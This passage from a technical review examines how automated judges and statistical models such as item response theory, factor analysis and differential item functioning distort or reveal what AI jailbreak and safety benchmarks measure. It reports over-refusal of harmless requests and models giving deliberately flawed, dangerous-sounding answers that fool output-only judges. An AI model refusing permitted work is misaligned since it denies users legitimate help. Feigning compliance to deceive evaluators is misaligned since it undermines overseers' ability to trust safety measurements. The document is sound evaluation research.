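Judges can react to how a response is written as well as to what it contains. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses from JailbreakBench's collection as bullet points, news reports and stories. A person who labelled the rewritten versions without seeing the judges' verdicts agreed almost perfectly with the original labels.

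The story versions caused three of the four judges to miss more harmful responses. The HarmBench classifier's false negative rate, the share of harmful responses that it marks as safe, rose from 0.12 to 0.36. ShieldGemma's rose from 0.50 to 0.70 and WildGuard's from 0.02 to 0.12. Llama Guard 3 instead flagged more harmless responses, raising its false positive rate from 0.12 to 0.18. Bullet points had little effect.

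The HarmBench classifier marked 55 of the 100 original responses as harmful but only 39 of the stories. Llama Guard marked 54 of the originals and 58 of the stories. A model that answers in stories would therefore have an attack success rate 16 points lower under the HarmBench classifier and four points higher under Llama Guard, with the same harmful content. The four-point rise is only four responses, but the 16-point drop is unlikely to be chance. A request for a story usually gets a story back, so in the experiments with restyled requests, part of the measured effect of a request's style may come from how the judge handles a response in that style.

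Apologies can also affect automated judges' verdicts. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 language models as judges of which of two responses was safer. In one test, the responses were identical except that one began with an apology, so the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic version almost every time, and most of the other judges also tended to favor it. Cohere's Command R tended to favor the version without the apology, while the larger Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

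The preference of up to 98 percent in this experiment was for nearly identical pairs. In a more realistic test, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared responses from different models and added an apology to all of one model's responses. This raised that model's share of wins by up to 15 points, but lowered it by eight when Command R was the judge. In both tests the judge compared two responses, whereas an attack success rate usually comes from judging each response alone, so the size of the effect may differ. Keyword matching, however, always counts a harmful answer that opens with a listed apology as a refusal.

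*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) found that some models answer harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but is useless because of subtle errors. These responses fooled every tested judge that reads only the output, although simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity could detect them. More capable models were better at producing such responses. A judge with expert knowledge of chemistry or computer security might catch the errors, but a judge that rates how specific and convincing a response is will score a convincing but useless response highly.

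Judges make the opposite error when an attack puts harmful content into a form they don't recognise. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven judges on more than 35,000 responses to transformed requests in Chinese. For two attacks based on acrostics, no judge found more than about a quarter of the unsafe responses, and the worst found about 1 percent. According to the reference labels, these two attacks had the highest rates of unsafe responses in the study. A ranking based on the judges' verdicts could therefore place the strongest attacks near the bottom.

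### Errors that differ between target models

As the formal argument showed, a judge's errors threaten the order of models only if they differ from one model to another. In the data from Nguyen and colleagues, the order of the models was much steadier than the order of the attacks. Averaged over the eight attacks, these are the success rates in percent:

| Judge | Vicuna | Qwen3 8B | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
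| Keyword matching | 87 | 74 | 45 |
| Trained classifier | 28 | 18 | 15 |
| Qwen3 30B | 47 | 23 | 10 |

Averaged over attacks, every judge gives Vicuna the highest attack success rate and Llama 2 the lowest, but Qwen3 8B exceeds Llama 2 by 29, 3 or 13 points depending on the judge. The judges' rankings agree less on individual attacks. With PAIR, the classifier rated Llama 2 the easiest of the three models to break, with 30 successes out of 50, while Qwen3 30B rated it the hardest, with 4. Averaging over varied attacks seems to cancel some of the judges' peculiarities, although three models with large gaps between them are easy to rank.

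Random errors do little damage to a ranking when there are enough responses. In 1,000 simulations, *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark of safety across countries, randomly flipped verdicts at roughly the rates at which its judge had disagreed with people. The average rank correlation with the original order of the models stayed between 0.93 and 0.98. As the paper notes, this doesn't rule out systematic bias. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's data, bias had a much larger effect than random error. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7 percent of its verdicts when they ran it again on the same pairs, which moved the models' shares of wins by only half a point, while its bias towards apologies moved them by 15 points.

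When a judge's error rates are the same for every model, the models keep their order but the gaps between their scores shrink. The judge in the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) misses 16.4 percent of hazardous responses and flags 37.9 percent of safe ones. By the judge equation, a true gap of 20 points between two models would appear as about nine points. The benchmark grades each system against a fixed reference system so that shared errors partly cancel, but its documentation warns that the errors may differ between systems and so may not cancel evenly.

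A judge's false positive rate is likely to differ between models, because it depends on what a model does instead of complying, and developers train models to decline in different ways. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2 percent of blunt refusals and 40 percent of evasive answers that discuss the subject without helping. A model that always refuses bluntly would have a measured attack success rate of 2 percent, and one that always evades would have a rate of 40 percent, although neither has helped anyone. Answers that sound dangerous but are useless have the same effect. Panfilov and colleagues found that the tendency to give such answers varied unpredictably even within one family of models, so the models that give them would look less safe than others in the family that refuse outright.

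*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that smaller models' responses were slightly harder to judge than larger models', and that the hardest attack to judge differed between models. But as with models C and D, accuracy alone doesn't show whether a judge overstates or understates attack success.

### Severity as a parameter

Examination boards have a related problem, since some markers are harsher than others. Their usual tool is an extension of the Rasch model, which is the logistic model from item response theory with the same discrimination for every item. It gives each marker a parameter of their own. Applied to a judge that marks responses as harmful or harmless, it becomes

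log-odds of a harmful verdict = h − b − v,

where h is how harmful the response is (the trait), b is the difficulty of the item, here the question that the judge has to answer, and v is the judge's severity. In this convention, a severe judge demands more before it calls something harmful, so higher severity means a lower attack success rate. If h − b = 1, a judge with v = 0 gives a harmful verdict 73 percent of the time, and one with v = 1 does so 50 percent of the time.

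The model shows why testers like to use one judge for everything. For two responses with harmfulness h₁ and h₂, the difference in log-odds is h₁ − h₂, whatever the judge's severity. The difference in percentage points does depend on severity. If h − b is 1 for one response and 0 for the other, a judge with v = 0 gives probabilities of 73 and 50 percent, while a very severe judge with v = 3 gives 12 and 5 percent. The order is the same, but the gap shrinks from 23 points to 7.

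Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, fitted models of this kind to hate speech ratings, with an extra term for the steps of the rating scale. They had nine language models rate social media comments that people had already rated on ten questions. All nine were less severe than the median person, meaning they called comments hateful more readily. In a larger set of 33 models, more capable ones tended to be more severe (a correlation of 0.52). Replacing a benchmark's judge with a newer model may therefore lower the reported attack success rates even if the target models have not changed. Reversing the order of the questions in the prompt reduced by nearly half the odds that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would choose the more hateful of two neighbouring ratings.

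The cancellation fails if a judge's severity depends on whose response it is reading. Sachdeva and Boudol tested for this by adding a term w for each combination of judge and group:

log-odds = h − b − v − w.

Psychometricians call a non-zero w *differential rater functioning*, the counterpart for judges of differential item functioning. This study had one w term for each pairing of the nine judges with the 14 identities that the comments targeted, and 82 of the 126 terms were statistically significant. All nine judges rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than their general severity predicted, and most rated comments about gay people as less hateful than predicted. With nearly 6,000 comments, even a small term can be statistically significant.

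These comments were written by people and are not responses to jailbreaks, and Sachdeva and Boudol only propose applying the method to models' outputs. The adaptation would be simple, with target models replacing the groups and w measuring how much harsher or milder a judge is with each model. If w were 1 for one model's responses and 0 for another's, a judge with v = 0 would flag equally harmful responses (h − b = 1) 50 percent of the time for the first model and 73 percent for the second.

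### Shared judges and panels

A shared judge gives every model the same v, but it doesn't make w zero. Two laboratories that give the same scoring instructions to different judges may also be applying different criteria. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges safety definitions that departed from the usual ones, such as one that allowed a normally forbidden subject. The judges mostly kept applying their own criteria for what is unsafe. They didn't ignore the prompt altogether, since explanations of unfamiliar slang improved their verdicts.

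Panels of judges are a popular remedy, and they help when the judges make different mistakes. Three judges that are each right 80 percent of the time, with independent errors, reach a correct majority verdict about 90 percent of the time. If they always err on the same responses, the majority is right only 80 percent of the time. A panel that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant assembled from judges with opposite leanings was less sensitive to apologies and to the order of the responses than most single judges, though not immune.

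Safety judges share many of their errors. On several requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the four judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. The audit also measured each judge's accuracy on the responses that all the others had misjudged. If the errors were independent, that accuracy would have been unchanged, but one judge's fell from 54 percent to 17 percent. The MLCommons judge is itself a panel, the best of several that its builders tried, and it still has a 37.9 percent false positive rate. The fakes that Panfilov and colleagues describe fooled every judge they tested that reads only the output, so no vote among such judges would have caught them.

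Adding a severity parameter for each judge does not solve this either. Suppose every judge on a panel is too harsh on one model by the same amount. Raising h for all that model's responses would fit the verdicts exactly as well as changing w for every judge, so we can't tell from the verdicts whether the model is less safe or the judges are biased against it. Because comparing judges reveals only how they differ, Sachdeva and Boudol fixed h at the values from the human ratings. A safety benchmark would similarly need people to label responses from each target model.

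*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) partly does this by publishing its judge's false positive and false negative rates for each target model, based on 600 human-labelled responses. It calls the breakdown preliminary, and a firm one would need more labels. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference in false positive rates like the one between C (0.16) and D (0.30), people would have to label about 140 real failures from each model. A similar calculation applies to the successes, but a well-defended model may not have 140 of them.

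## Statistical tests of whether a safety benchmark measures one trait

Even if the judge makes no mistakes, the mix of requests in a benchmark can change which of two models has the lower attack success rate. Under the logistic model, two language models keep the same order on any set of items, apart from chance, but only if all the items depend on the same trait. Suppose model G complies with 10 percent of direct requests for harmful instructions and 50 percent of requests to reproduce copyrighted text, while model H complies with 20 percent of each. G has the lower rate if less than a quarter of the requests concern copyright, and H has it if more do. The share in HarmBench is roughly a quarter, so the two would score about the same there.

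A total over several attributes can still be useful. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) mentions the Apgar score, which adds up five signs of a newborn's health that need not go together. But a doctor chose those signs to inform a decision, whereas the weight of each attribute in a safety benchmark depends on how many requests of each kind the builders happened to collect.

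### How the tests work

One test uses the correlations between items, which show whether models that pass one item also tend to pass another. The analyst calculates the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which measure how much of the variation lies along each independent direction in which models differ. The eigenvalues add up to the number of items. If ten items all correlate with each other at 0.5, the first eigenvalue is 5.5 and the other nine are 0.5 each. If the items form two unrelated groups of five, with correlations of 0.5 within each group, two eigenvalues are 3 and the other eight are 0.5.

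Even in random data, some eigenvalues are larger than others by chance. In parallel analysis, the analyst therefore generates random tables of the same size and counts how many real eigenvalues exceed the random ones. A cruder rule uses only the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second.

Factor analysis models the correlations among items or benchmarks using a small number of underlying factors, which may themselves be correlated. Each item or benchmark has a loading on each factor, and the analyst adds factors until the model fits well enough.

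A third approach is to hide some of the responses, fit a statistical model to the rest and see how well it predicts the hidden ones. A common measure is log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the statistical model gave to what happened. Perfect prediction scores 0, and always guessing 50:50 scores 0.69. Adding traits to the statistical model can always improve its fit to the responses used to fit it, but traits that capture only noise will not improve its predictions of the hidden ones.

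### Three groups of requests in HarmBench

Stewart and colleagues applied these tests to HELM Safety's results for 81 models on 398 HarmBench items. Two language models had rated each response on a five-point scale, and a response passed only if both gave it the top mark. The items fall into three groups: 199 standard items, which ask directly for something harmful; 99 contextual items, which place the request in a longer scenario; and 100 copyright items, which ask for protected text. The researchers hid a fifth of the responses, repeated this with five different random splits, and compared statistical models with one or more traits:

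| Statistical model | Traits | Log-loss on hidden responses |
|---|---|---|
| Same discrimination for every item | 1 | 0.330 |
| Discrimination varies, and each item has a minimum chance of a pass | 1 | 0.322 |
| Every item may depend on both traits | 2 | 0.287 |
| Standard, contextual and copyright | 3 | 0.258 |
| HarmBench's seven harm subjects | 7 | 0.255 |

The three-trait model beat the best one-trait model in all five splits. Stewart and colleagues prefer it to the seven-trait version, which predicts almost equally well but needs more parameters. For comparison, predicting the overall pass rate of 67 percent for every response would give a log-loss of about 0.63. Most of the improvement over this baseline therefore comes from one trait together with differences between items, and separating the groups adds a smaller but consistent improvement.

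The usual two-parameter model with one trait did much worse, at 0.470, probably because the fitting procedure failed. The version with the same discrimination for every item is a special case of this model, so the two-parameter model should match the responses used for fitting at least as well, but it matched them much worse. The fair comparisons are 0.322 with 0.258 or, if both models use the same discrimination for every item, 0.330 with 0.263.

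The standard and contextual traits correlate at 0.785, while copyright correlates at 0.451 with the standard trait and 0.603 with the contextual trait. If the traits are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.785 means that the two scales would rank about one pair of models in five in opposite orders. At 0.451, they would do so for about one pair in three. Stewart and colleagues suggest that copyright stands apart because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it in training. A model that has not memorised a song's lyrics cannot reproduce them, even if it does not refuse the request.

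They also repeated the comparison without the copyright items. The two-trait model again predicted better than the one-trait model in every split, with a log-loss of 0.278 against 0.293. This gap is about a quarter as large as the one on the full set, so the copyright items seem to account for most of the evidence against a single trait. The one-trait model here was also the two-parameter model that had fitted so badly before, and part of the remaining gap could come from that poor fit. Stewart and colleagues say that the result does not establish two distinct attributes.

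Their eigenvalue test also suggests that the benchmark measures more than one trait, since several eigenvalues after the first exceeded those from random pass-or-fail tables. This is weak evidence on its own, because pass-or-fail items of very different difficulty can produce extra eigenvalues even when they all measure a single trait.

HELM Safety's three other datasets of harmful requests are too saturated for such tests, because nearly every model passes nearly every item. Most of the differences between models on the leaderboard therefore come from the fourth dataset, a quarter of which tests copyright.

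### Three factors in eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for factors behind whole benchmarks. They estimated each model's trait separately on eight benchmarks and then ran a factor analysis on the eight sets of estimates. Of the 192 models they had collected, 134 had a valid score on every item and entered this analysis. One factor explained 47 percent of the variance, two explained 69 percent and three explained 77 percent. The researchers chose three and named them:

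| Factor | Benchmarks | Type of judge |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Adversarial Humanities Benchmark and, in the opposite direction, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Text-similarity model, trained classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Keyword matching |

The trait estimates from HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so the two benchmarks rank models in much the same way. Refusal strictness correlates at 0.65 with contextual harm and hardly at all with truthfulness (0.01).

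The evidence for exactly three factors is mixed. A common index of fit passes its usual threshold of 0.95 only with three factors (0.97, against 0.88 with two), while another never reaches a good value. Parallel analysis supports two or three factors, depending on the variant. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted models with several traits directly to the individual responses, the two-trait model scored best on a criterion that penalises extra parameters. They treat "at least two" as the firm conclusion, and all of these tests rejected a single trait.

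The judge types in the right-hand column of the table suggest a reason to doubt the names of the factors. HarmBench, Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench are all lists of harmful requests, yet each belongs to a different factor and has a different type of judge. The third factor consists of the only two benchmarks scored by keyword matching, so it may partly reflect how often a model uses the stock phrases that the judge looks for, and only partly how the model handles harm in context.

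Other data show that scoring format can affect whether two benchmarks rank models alike. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks of ability and safety. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted a higher correlation about twice as strongly as a shared subject did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they grouped scoring formats into just language-model judges and everything else, a shared subject no longer predicted a higher correlation. One refusal benchmark with multiple-choice answers resembled other multiple-choice tests more than refusal benchmarks with written answers.

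The eight-benchmark study cannot separate the effect of the requests from the effect of the judge, because each benchmark kept its own judge. Rescoring all the written responses with a single judge would help separate the two. If AdvBench then loaded on the same factor as HarmBench, the third factor would be mostly a product of the scoring.

### Refusing more of everything

OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful, and a model passes by answering them. Scores on it correlate negatively with scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench (−0.77 to −0.67). Models that refuse harmful requests more often therefore also tend to refuse harmless ones more often, a behavior researchers call over-refusal.

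A developer can lower a model's attack success rate without making the model any better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose a model complies with 30 percent of harmful requests and answers 90 percent of harmless ones, and its developer adds a filter that blocks a third of all its answers at random. The attack success rate falls to 20 percent, and the share of harmless requests answered falls to 60 percent. Anyone who looks only at the attack success rate will conclude that the model has become safer.

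Adding an over-refusal test to the average may not prevent this. Five of the eight benchmarks score models on refusing harmful requests, and only OR-Bench-Hard tests purely whether they answer harmless ones. If the filter raised each of the five scores by 10 points, lowered OR-Bench-Hard by 30 and left the other two unchanged, the average over all eight would still rise by 2.5 points. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also warn that a model can raise its total safety score by refusing indiscriminately.

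With the original scoring, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard have an average correlation of −0.18 with each other, so averaging their scores mixes opposed quantities. Reversing the direction of OR-Bench-Hard raises the average correlation to 0.78, and the three then form a coherent scale. But that scale measures strictness, and a model scores higher on it by refusing harmless requests. A set of benchmarks can therefore measure one trait well even if that trait isn't what people mean by safety.

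Desai and colleagues found the same opposition with different benchmarks. For each pair of benchmarks, they compared how well two statistical models predicted passes and failures. One model had a single shared trait, and the other had a separate trait for each benchmark. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher predicted probability of passing than a randomly chosen failure. Separate traits raised the AUC by an average of 0.021 for pairs of refusal benchmarks and 0.062 for pairs of one refusal and one over-refusal benchmark, the largest gain for any pairing of subjects.

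Refusal and over-refusal may still be related traits. The shared-trait model assumes that a higher trait can only raise the chance of a pass, so it would also fit badly if one trait raised the refusal score and lowered the over-refusal score. Desai and colleagues reversed the scores of some other benchmarks for this reason, but they do not mention doing so for this pair. We would expect both their result and the negative correlations if models differed mainly in how readily they refuse, which the measure c captured in the experiments with system prompts.

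However, a correlation of −0.7 leaves about half of the variance in OR-Bench-Hard unexplained. Some of that variance is noise, but some probably reflects how well models tell harmful requests from harmless ones. That skill is closer to what most people want from safety training, and a benchmark made up only of harmful requests can't measure it.

A scoring rule can reward indiscriminate caution even when a test contains harmless cases. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) examined R-Judge, in which models decide whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. Its main metric, F1, gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record. If a share π of the records is unsafe, always answering "unsafe" scores 2π/(1 + π), or 0.690 with π = 0.527. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

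The same study shows how easily a small sample can suggest a trade-off. Among the first seven models, those that refused more harmful tasks on another benchmark, AgentHarm, were worse at recognising safe records in R-Judge, with a rank correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative. Their parallel analysis found no factors, which they attribute to having too few models. The negative correlations with OR-Bench-Hard come from 134 models, so chance is a much less likely explanation.

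### One dominant factor in MultiJail

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) concluded the opposite, that safety is mainly one-dimensional. They tested 61 model configurations on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, above their threshold of 3 for accepting a single trait.

After fitting a single trait, Zhang and colleagues also calculated the correlations that remained between prompts. These averaged 0.027 within a harm category and 0.004 between categories, both below the usual 0.2 threshold for concern. If models had separate tendencies to refuse requests about weapons and requests about fraud, the within-category average should have been clearly higher. On a second dataset, XSafety, the eigenvalue ratio was only 3.31, and Zhang and colleagues call the case for one trait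 there borderline.

A high ratio shows that one factor dominates, which is a weaker claim than that there is only one. Take a long test with two equal halves, each driven by its own trait, and suppose that every item depends on its trait equally strongly. If the two traits correlate at φ (phi), the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second approaches

(1 + φ) / (1 − φ).

The standard and contextual traits in HarmBench have a correlation of φ = 0.785, which gives a ratio of 1.785/0.215, or 8.3. A test of two traits as distinct as those could have a higher ratio than MultiJail. The cut-off of 3 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.5, at which a third of all pairs of models would rank in opposite orders on the two traits. Real tests are less regular than this example, but the example shows that the results for MultiJail and HarmBench could both be right.

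Zhang and colleagues also cite research which found that a single direction in a language model's internal activity largely controls refusal. This supports a shared mechanism within each model, but it doesn't show that models differ from one another in only one way. Two models might refuse by the same mechanism and still differ in which requests trigger it.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies used different requests. MultiJail's 18 harm categories do not include copyright, the group that differed most from the others in HarmBench, and its prompts are mostly short, direct questions like HarmBench's standard items. Correlations between HarmBench's harm subjects, excluding copyright, are mostly between 0.65 and 0.85. This fits the finding that models that refuse one kind of direct request generally refuse others.

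Even two studies that use HarmBench may not have tested the same thing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues kept 296 of its items, 196 of them standard, and left out about a hundred of the contextual and copyright items without saying which. If they left out the copyright items, their version is a purer test of refusal than the one in HELM Safety, which might help explain why their version correlates highly with SORRY-Bench.

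A study of one benchmark is also more likely to find one trait than a study of eight. Zhang and colleagues scored every response with the same judge and instructions, whereas the eight benchmarks in the other study differed in how they were scored and what they were meant to measure. A test of truthfulness need not rank models the same way as a test of refusal. The eight-benchmark study is therefore good evidence against treating an overall safety score as a measure of one trait, but weaker evidence about whether refusal itself is one trait.

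The choice of models also affects these tests. The 61 configurations in the MultiJail study are versions of only 16 models, most of which were run at four sampling settings. Two configurations of the same model differed by an average of 0.044 on the trait scale, compared with 0.465 for configurations of different models that had similar attack success rates. The study therefore has close to 16 independent test-takers for counting traits. Eight of the 61 configurations were versions of xAI's Grok that answer without first reasoning, and they were much less safe than the rest, with an average trait of −0.36 against 0.92 overall. A group that fails many items together makes those items correlate, which raises the first eigenvalue even if the items depend on different traits.

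Zhang and colleagues refitted their statistical model to one configuration of each of the 16 language models and got almost the same ranking. But both fits assumed a single trait, so their agreement doesn't show how many traits the benchmark measures. The other two studies also include models that may not be independent. Stewart and colleagues warn that models from one developer are not independent because they share training methods, and 36 of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected are from Alibaba's Qwen family.

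The number of responses per prompt can also change the result. Zhang and colleagues simulated data with exactly one trait and found that the first component explained 24 percent of the variance with one response per prompt and 73 percent with ten. They collected ten responses per prompt on MultiJail but only one on XSafety, so the lower ratio on XSafety may come from noise rather than a second trait.

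It is plausible that models have a single general tendency to refuse direct harmful requests, at least when one judge does all the scoring. The evidence does not support extending that tendency to copyright, and it is unclear whether responses to requests inside longer scenarios reflect a separate trait.

### What good prediction proves about a trait

Many researchers assume a single trait because it works well enough in practice. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted the two-parameter model with one trait to each of six benchmarks to find shorter tests. For one of these, HarmBench, it used HELM Safety data for 77 models, nearly the same responses that Stewart and colleagues used. On every benchmark, the estimated trait had a rank correlation of at least 0.97 with the raw safety score, and the predicted pass rates of the items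 had a typical error of at most 0.04. Spagliardi and colleagues conclude that the assumptions of item response theory appear reasonable for these benchmarks.

Neither result is good evidence that only one trait exists. The trait estimate and the raw score come from the same responses, so they should agree whatever the responses measure. In the simpler model with equal discrimination, they must agree if all models answer all items, because the estimated trait then depends only on the number of passes. Even a test that was half arithmetic and half spelling would then produce a perfect rank correlation. The match with the item pass rates is not much more informative, because the fitting adjusts each item's difficulty parameter to its pass rate. Spagliardi and colleagues say that this check tests fit, not prediction on new data, and they acknowledge that safety might not be a single trait.

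They also argue that the trait separates models whose raw scores are almost equal. On Anthropic Red Team, one of the saturated datasets, 67 of the 77 models scored above 0.95, but their trait estimates ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of that spread comes from the change of scale. Converting raw scores of 0.957 and 0.999 to log-odds, which doesn't require a trait, also moves them far apart, to about 3.1 and 6.9. On 1,000 items, the two scores differ by 42 responses, and the trait scale adds no data.

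One theoretical argument for expecting a single trait comes from *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026), which proposes that one ability dominates language models' test results because they all learned by predicting internet text. The argument is about ability tests, and Desai and colleagues' results suggest that it fits those better than safety tests. Using separate traits for two benchmarks of the same ability raised the AUC by only 0.012, compared with 0.032 for two benchmarks of the same safety subject. One likely reason is that refusal depends heavily on later training, which each developer does differently.

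The HarmBench audit hid responses at random, so the statistical models had already seen other responses from the same language models and to the same items. Predicting responses in a new setting, such as an unseen language, would be stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues set this harder test by hiding every response in one language. Their one-trait model, which also has terms for language, still reached an AUC of 0.875, while simple averages for each language did no better than chance. When they instead hid all responses from one developer's language models, the one-trait model reached 0.834, below the 0.863 reached by a table of average pass rates for each prompt and language. The one-trait model cannot estimate the traits of a developer's language models without any of their responses, so this test mostly shows how well its item parameters carry over to a new developer.

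## Statistical tests of whether prompts work alike for different models and languages

Even when all the prompts in a benchmark depend on one trait, some may show differential item functioning (DIF), meaning that they are harder for one developer's models than for equally safe models from another. If most of these prompts disadvantage the same developer, its models will have higher attack success rates than they should. Researchers usually identify equally safe models using the same responses that they want to test for DIF.

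### The Mantel-Haenszel procedure

One of the most popular tests for DIF comes from medical statistics. Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, proposed using it on test questions. It has four steps:

1. Estimate each test-taker's trait and sort the test-takers into bands with similar traits.
2. Within each band, count how many test-takers in each group pass the item and how many fail it.
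3. For each band, divide the odds of a pass in group 1 by the odds of a pass in group 2.
4. Combine the bands into one common odds ratio, giving more weight to larger bands.

If A and B are the passes and failures in group 1, C and D are those in group 2, and N is the number of test-takers in the band, then

common odds ratio = Σ(AD/N) / Σ(BC/N),

where the sums run over the bands. A value near 1 means that the item works alike for both groups.

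Suppose that two developers each have ten models in a less safe band and ten in a safer band, and that one prompt gives these results:

| Band | Group 1, pass / fail | Group 2, pass / fail | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less safe | 6 / 4 | 3 / 7 | 3.5 |
| Safer | 9 / 1 | 7 / 3 | 3.9 |

The common odds ratio is (42/20 + 27/20) / (12/20 + 7/20) = 3.45/0.95, or about 3.6. Among equally safe models, the odds of a safe response to this prompt are about 3.6 times as high for the first developer's models.

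Matching matters because a raw comparison mixes DIF with differences in overall safety. Suppose 50 percent of models in the less safe band and 90 percent of those in the safer band pass a prompt, regardless of developer. If one developer has 10 models in the less safe band and 30 in the safer band, 80 percent of its models will pass. If another has 30 and 10, 60 percent of its models will pass. The raw odds ratio between the two developers is 2.7, but the common odds ratio, which compares models within each band, is exactly 1.

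ETS, the testing organisation that published Holland and Thayer's report, sorts items into classes A, B and C for negligible, medium and large DIF. An item's class depends on a significance test as well as on the size of the DIF, as Paek and Holland (2025) explain in *A Note on Statistical Hypothesis Testing Based on Log Transformation*. The prompt in the table has an odds ratio of 3.6, which is large enough for class C. But with only 40 models the difference could be chance (p is about 0.09), so the prompt would be in class A.

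### OpenAI and Anthropic models on HarmBench

Stewart and colleagues used the procedure to compare 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on 398 HarmBench items. No other developer had the minimum of eight models. They estimated each model's trait from the whole benchmark and sorted the models into three bands.

With 398 items, a test that gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time would flag about 20 items by chance. To avoid this, Stewart and colleagues simulated 5,000 tables of responses in which no item had DIF and recorded the largest difference in each table. They flagged a real item only if its difference exceeded 95 percent of those maxima. If no item had DIF, the chance of flagging any item would be 5 percent.

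They flagged 13 items. They then estimated a separate trait for each of HarmBench's three types of request (standard, contextual and copyright) and matched the models on the trait for the type being tested. This left only one item flagged, a contextual one. A logistic regression that used the exact trait estimates instead of bands gave similar results, flagging 17 items without the separate traits and two with them.

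The drop could occur because the items measure more than one trait. Suppose that developer P's models are better at refusing copyright requests, and developer Q's are better at refusing direct requests for harmful instructions (the standard items). Models with equal total scores fall into the same band, but within that band P's models pass copyright items more often and Q's pass standard items more often, so many items appear to have DIF. Matching on copyright items alone puts P's models in a higher band, and the apparent DIF in those items disappears.

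But fewer flags do not prove that the items are fair. The finer trait is estimated from the same items being tested, so a bias or a real difference that affects many of them can change the trait estimate instead of producing flags. Suppose the judge misreads Q's way of declining copyright requests and wrongly fails a fifth of its safe responses. Q's estimated copyright trait then falls, so the procedure compares Q's models with models that really are less safe but pass about as often, and it flags no copyright item. Such a bias is possible here because one of HELM Safety's two judges was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which may read OpenAI's refusals differently from Anthropic's. Stewart and colleagues also warn that their result does not rule out real differences between developers on particular kinds of request.

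Smaller differences also remained after the finer matching. Under a weaker cut-off, applied to each item separately, 94 of the 398 items showed differences when models were matched on the single score, and 50 did when models were matched within request type. Chance would produce about 20.

Stewart and colleagues flagged no items when they compared closed and open models, whichever trait they used for matching, even though the 48 closed models passed 77.6 percent of items on average and the 33 open ones 50.7 percent. Matching removes such gaps in overall safety. The comparison between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models produced the 13 flags, although their averages were much closer, at 86.6 and 88.9 percent.

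The lack of flags is weaker evidence than it looks. A band that contains only closed models adds nothing to either sum in the formula, so a large gap between the open and closed groups leaves fewer useful comparisons. The open models also come from many developers, so each developer's peculiarities may cancel out.

Thirteen items are 3.3 percent of the benchmark, so they could change the difference between two developers' averages by at most 3.3 points, even if one developer's models passed all of them and the other's passed none. That is much less than the 27-point gap between closed and open models, but more than the 2.3-point gap between OpenAI and Anthropic.

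Odd results on an ability test item are often caused by a bad answer key. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, flagged items on which more capable models were less likely to match the official answer. Of the flagged items, 81 percent had a wrong or debatable official answer, compared with 3 percent of the others. The equivalent problems in a safety benchmark are a judge's mistakes and requests that are not really harmful, so researchers need to read the flagged items and the responses to them.

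### A statistical model for ten languages

Languages call for a different approach, since the same models answer every prompt in every language and a language can make all the prompts harder at once. When Zhang and colleagues tried the Mantel-Haenszel procedure on MultiJail, it gave no result for about a third of the combinations of prompt and language, because too many bands were sparse or empty. Their main analysis instead extends the two-parameter logistic model:

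P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_i [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (b_i + γ_L + τ_iL)]))

Here i is the prompt, j is the language model and L is the language. The parameters are:

- θ_j (theta), the safety of model j;
- δ_jL (delta), the change in that model's safety when it works in language L;
- b_i, the hardness of prompt i, meaning how hard it is for a model to stay safe on it in English;
- γ_L (gamma), the difficulty that language L adds to every prompt;
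- τ_iL (tau), the gap that remains for this prompt in this language;
- a_i, the prompt's discrimination, which is the same in every language.

Zhang and colleagues set δ, γ and τ to zero in English. A prompt with a non-zero τ shows DIF. For example, if a = 1, θ = 1 and b = −1.5, the model responds safely in English with probability 0.92. If Swahili has γ = 0.5 and the model's δ is 0, the probability in Swahili falls to 0.88 on a prompt with τ = 0 and to 0.50 on a prompt with τ = 2.

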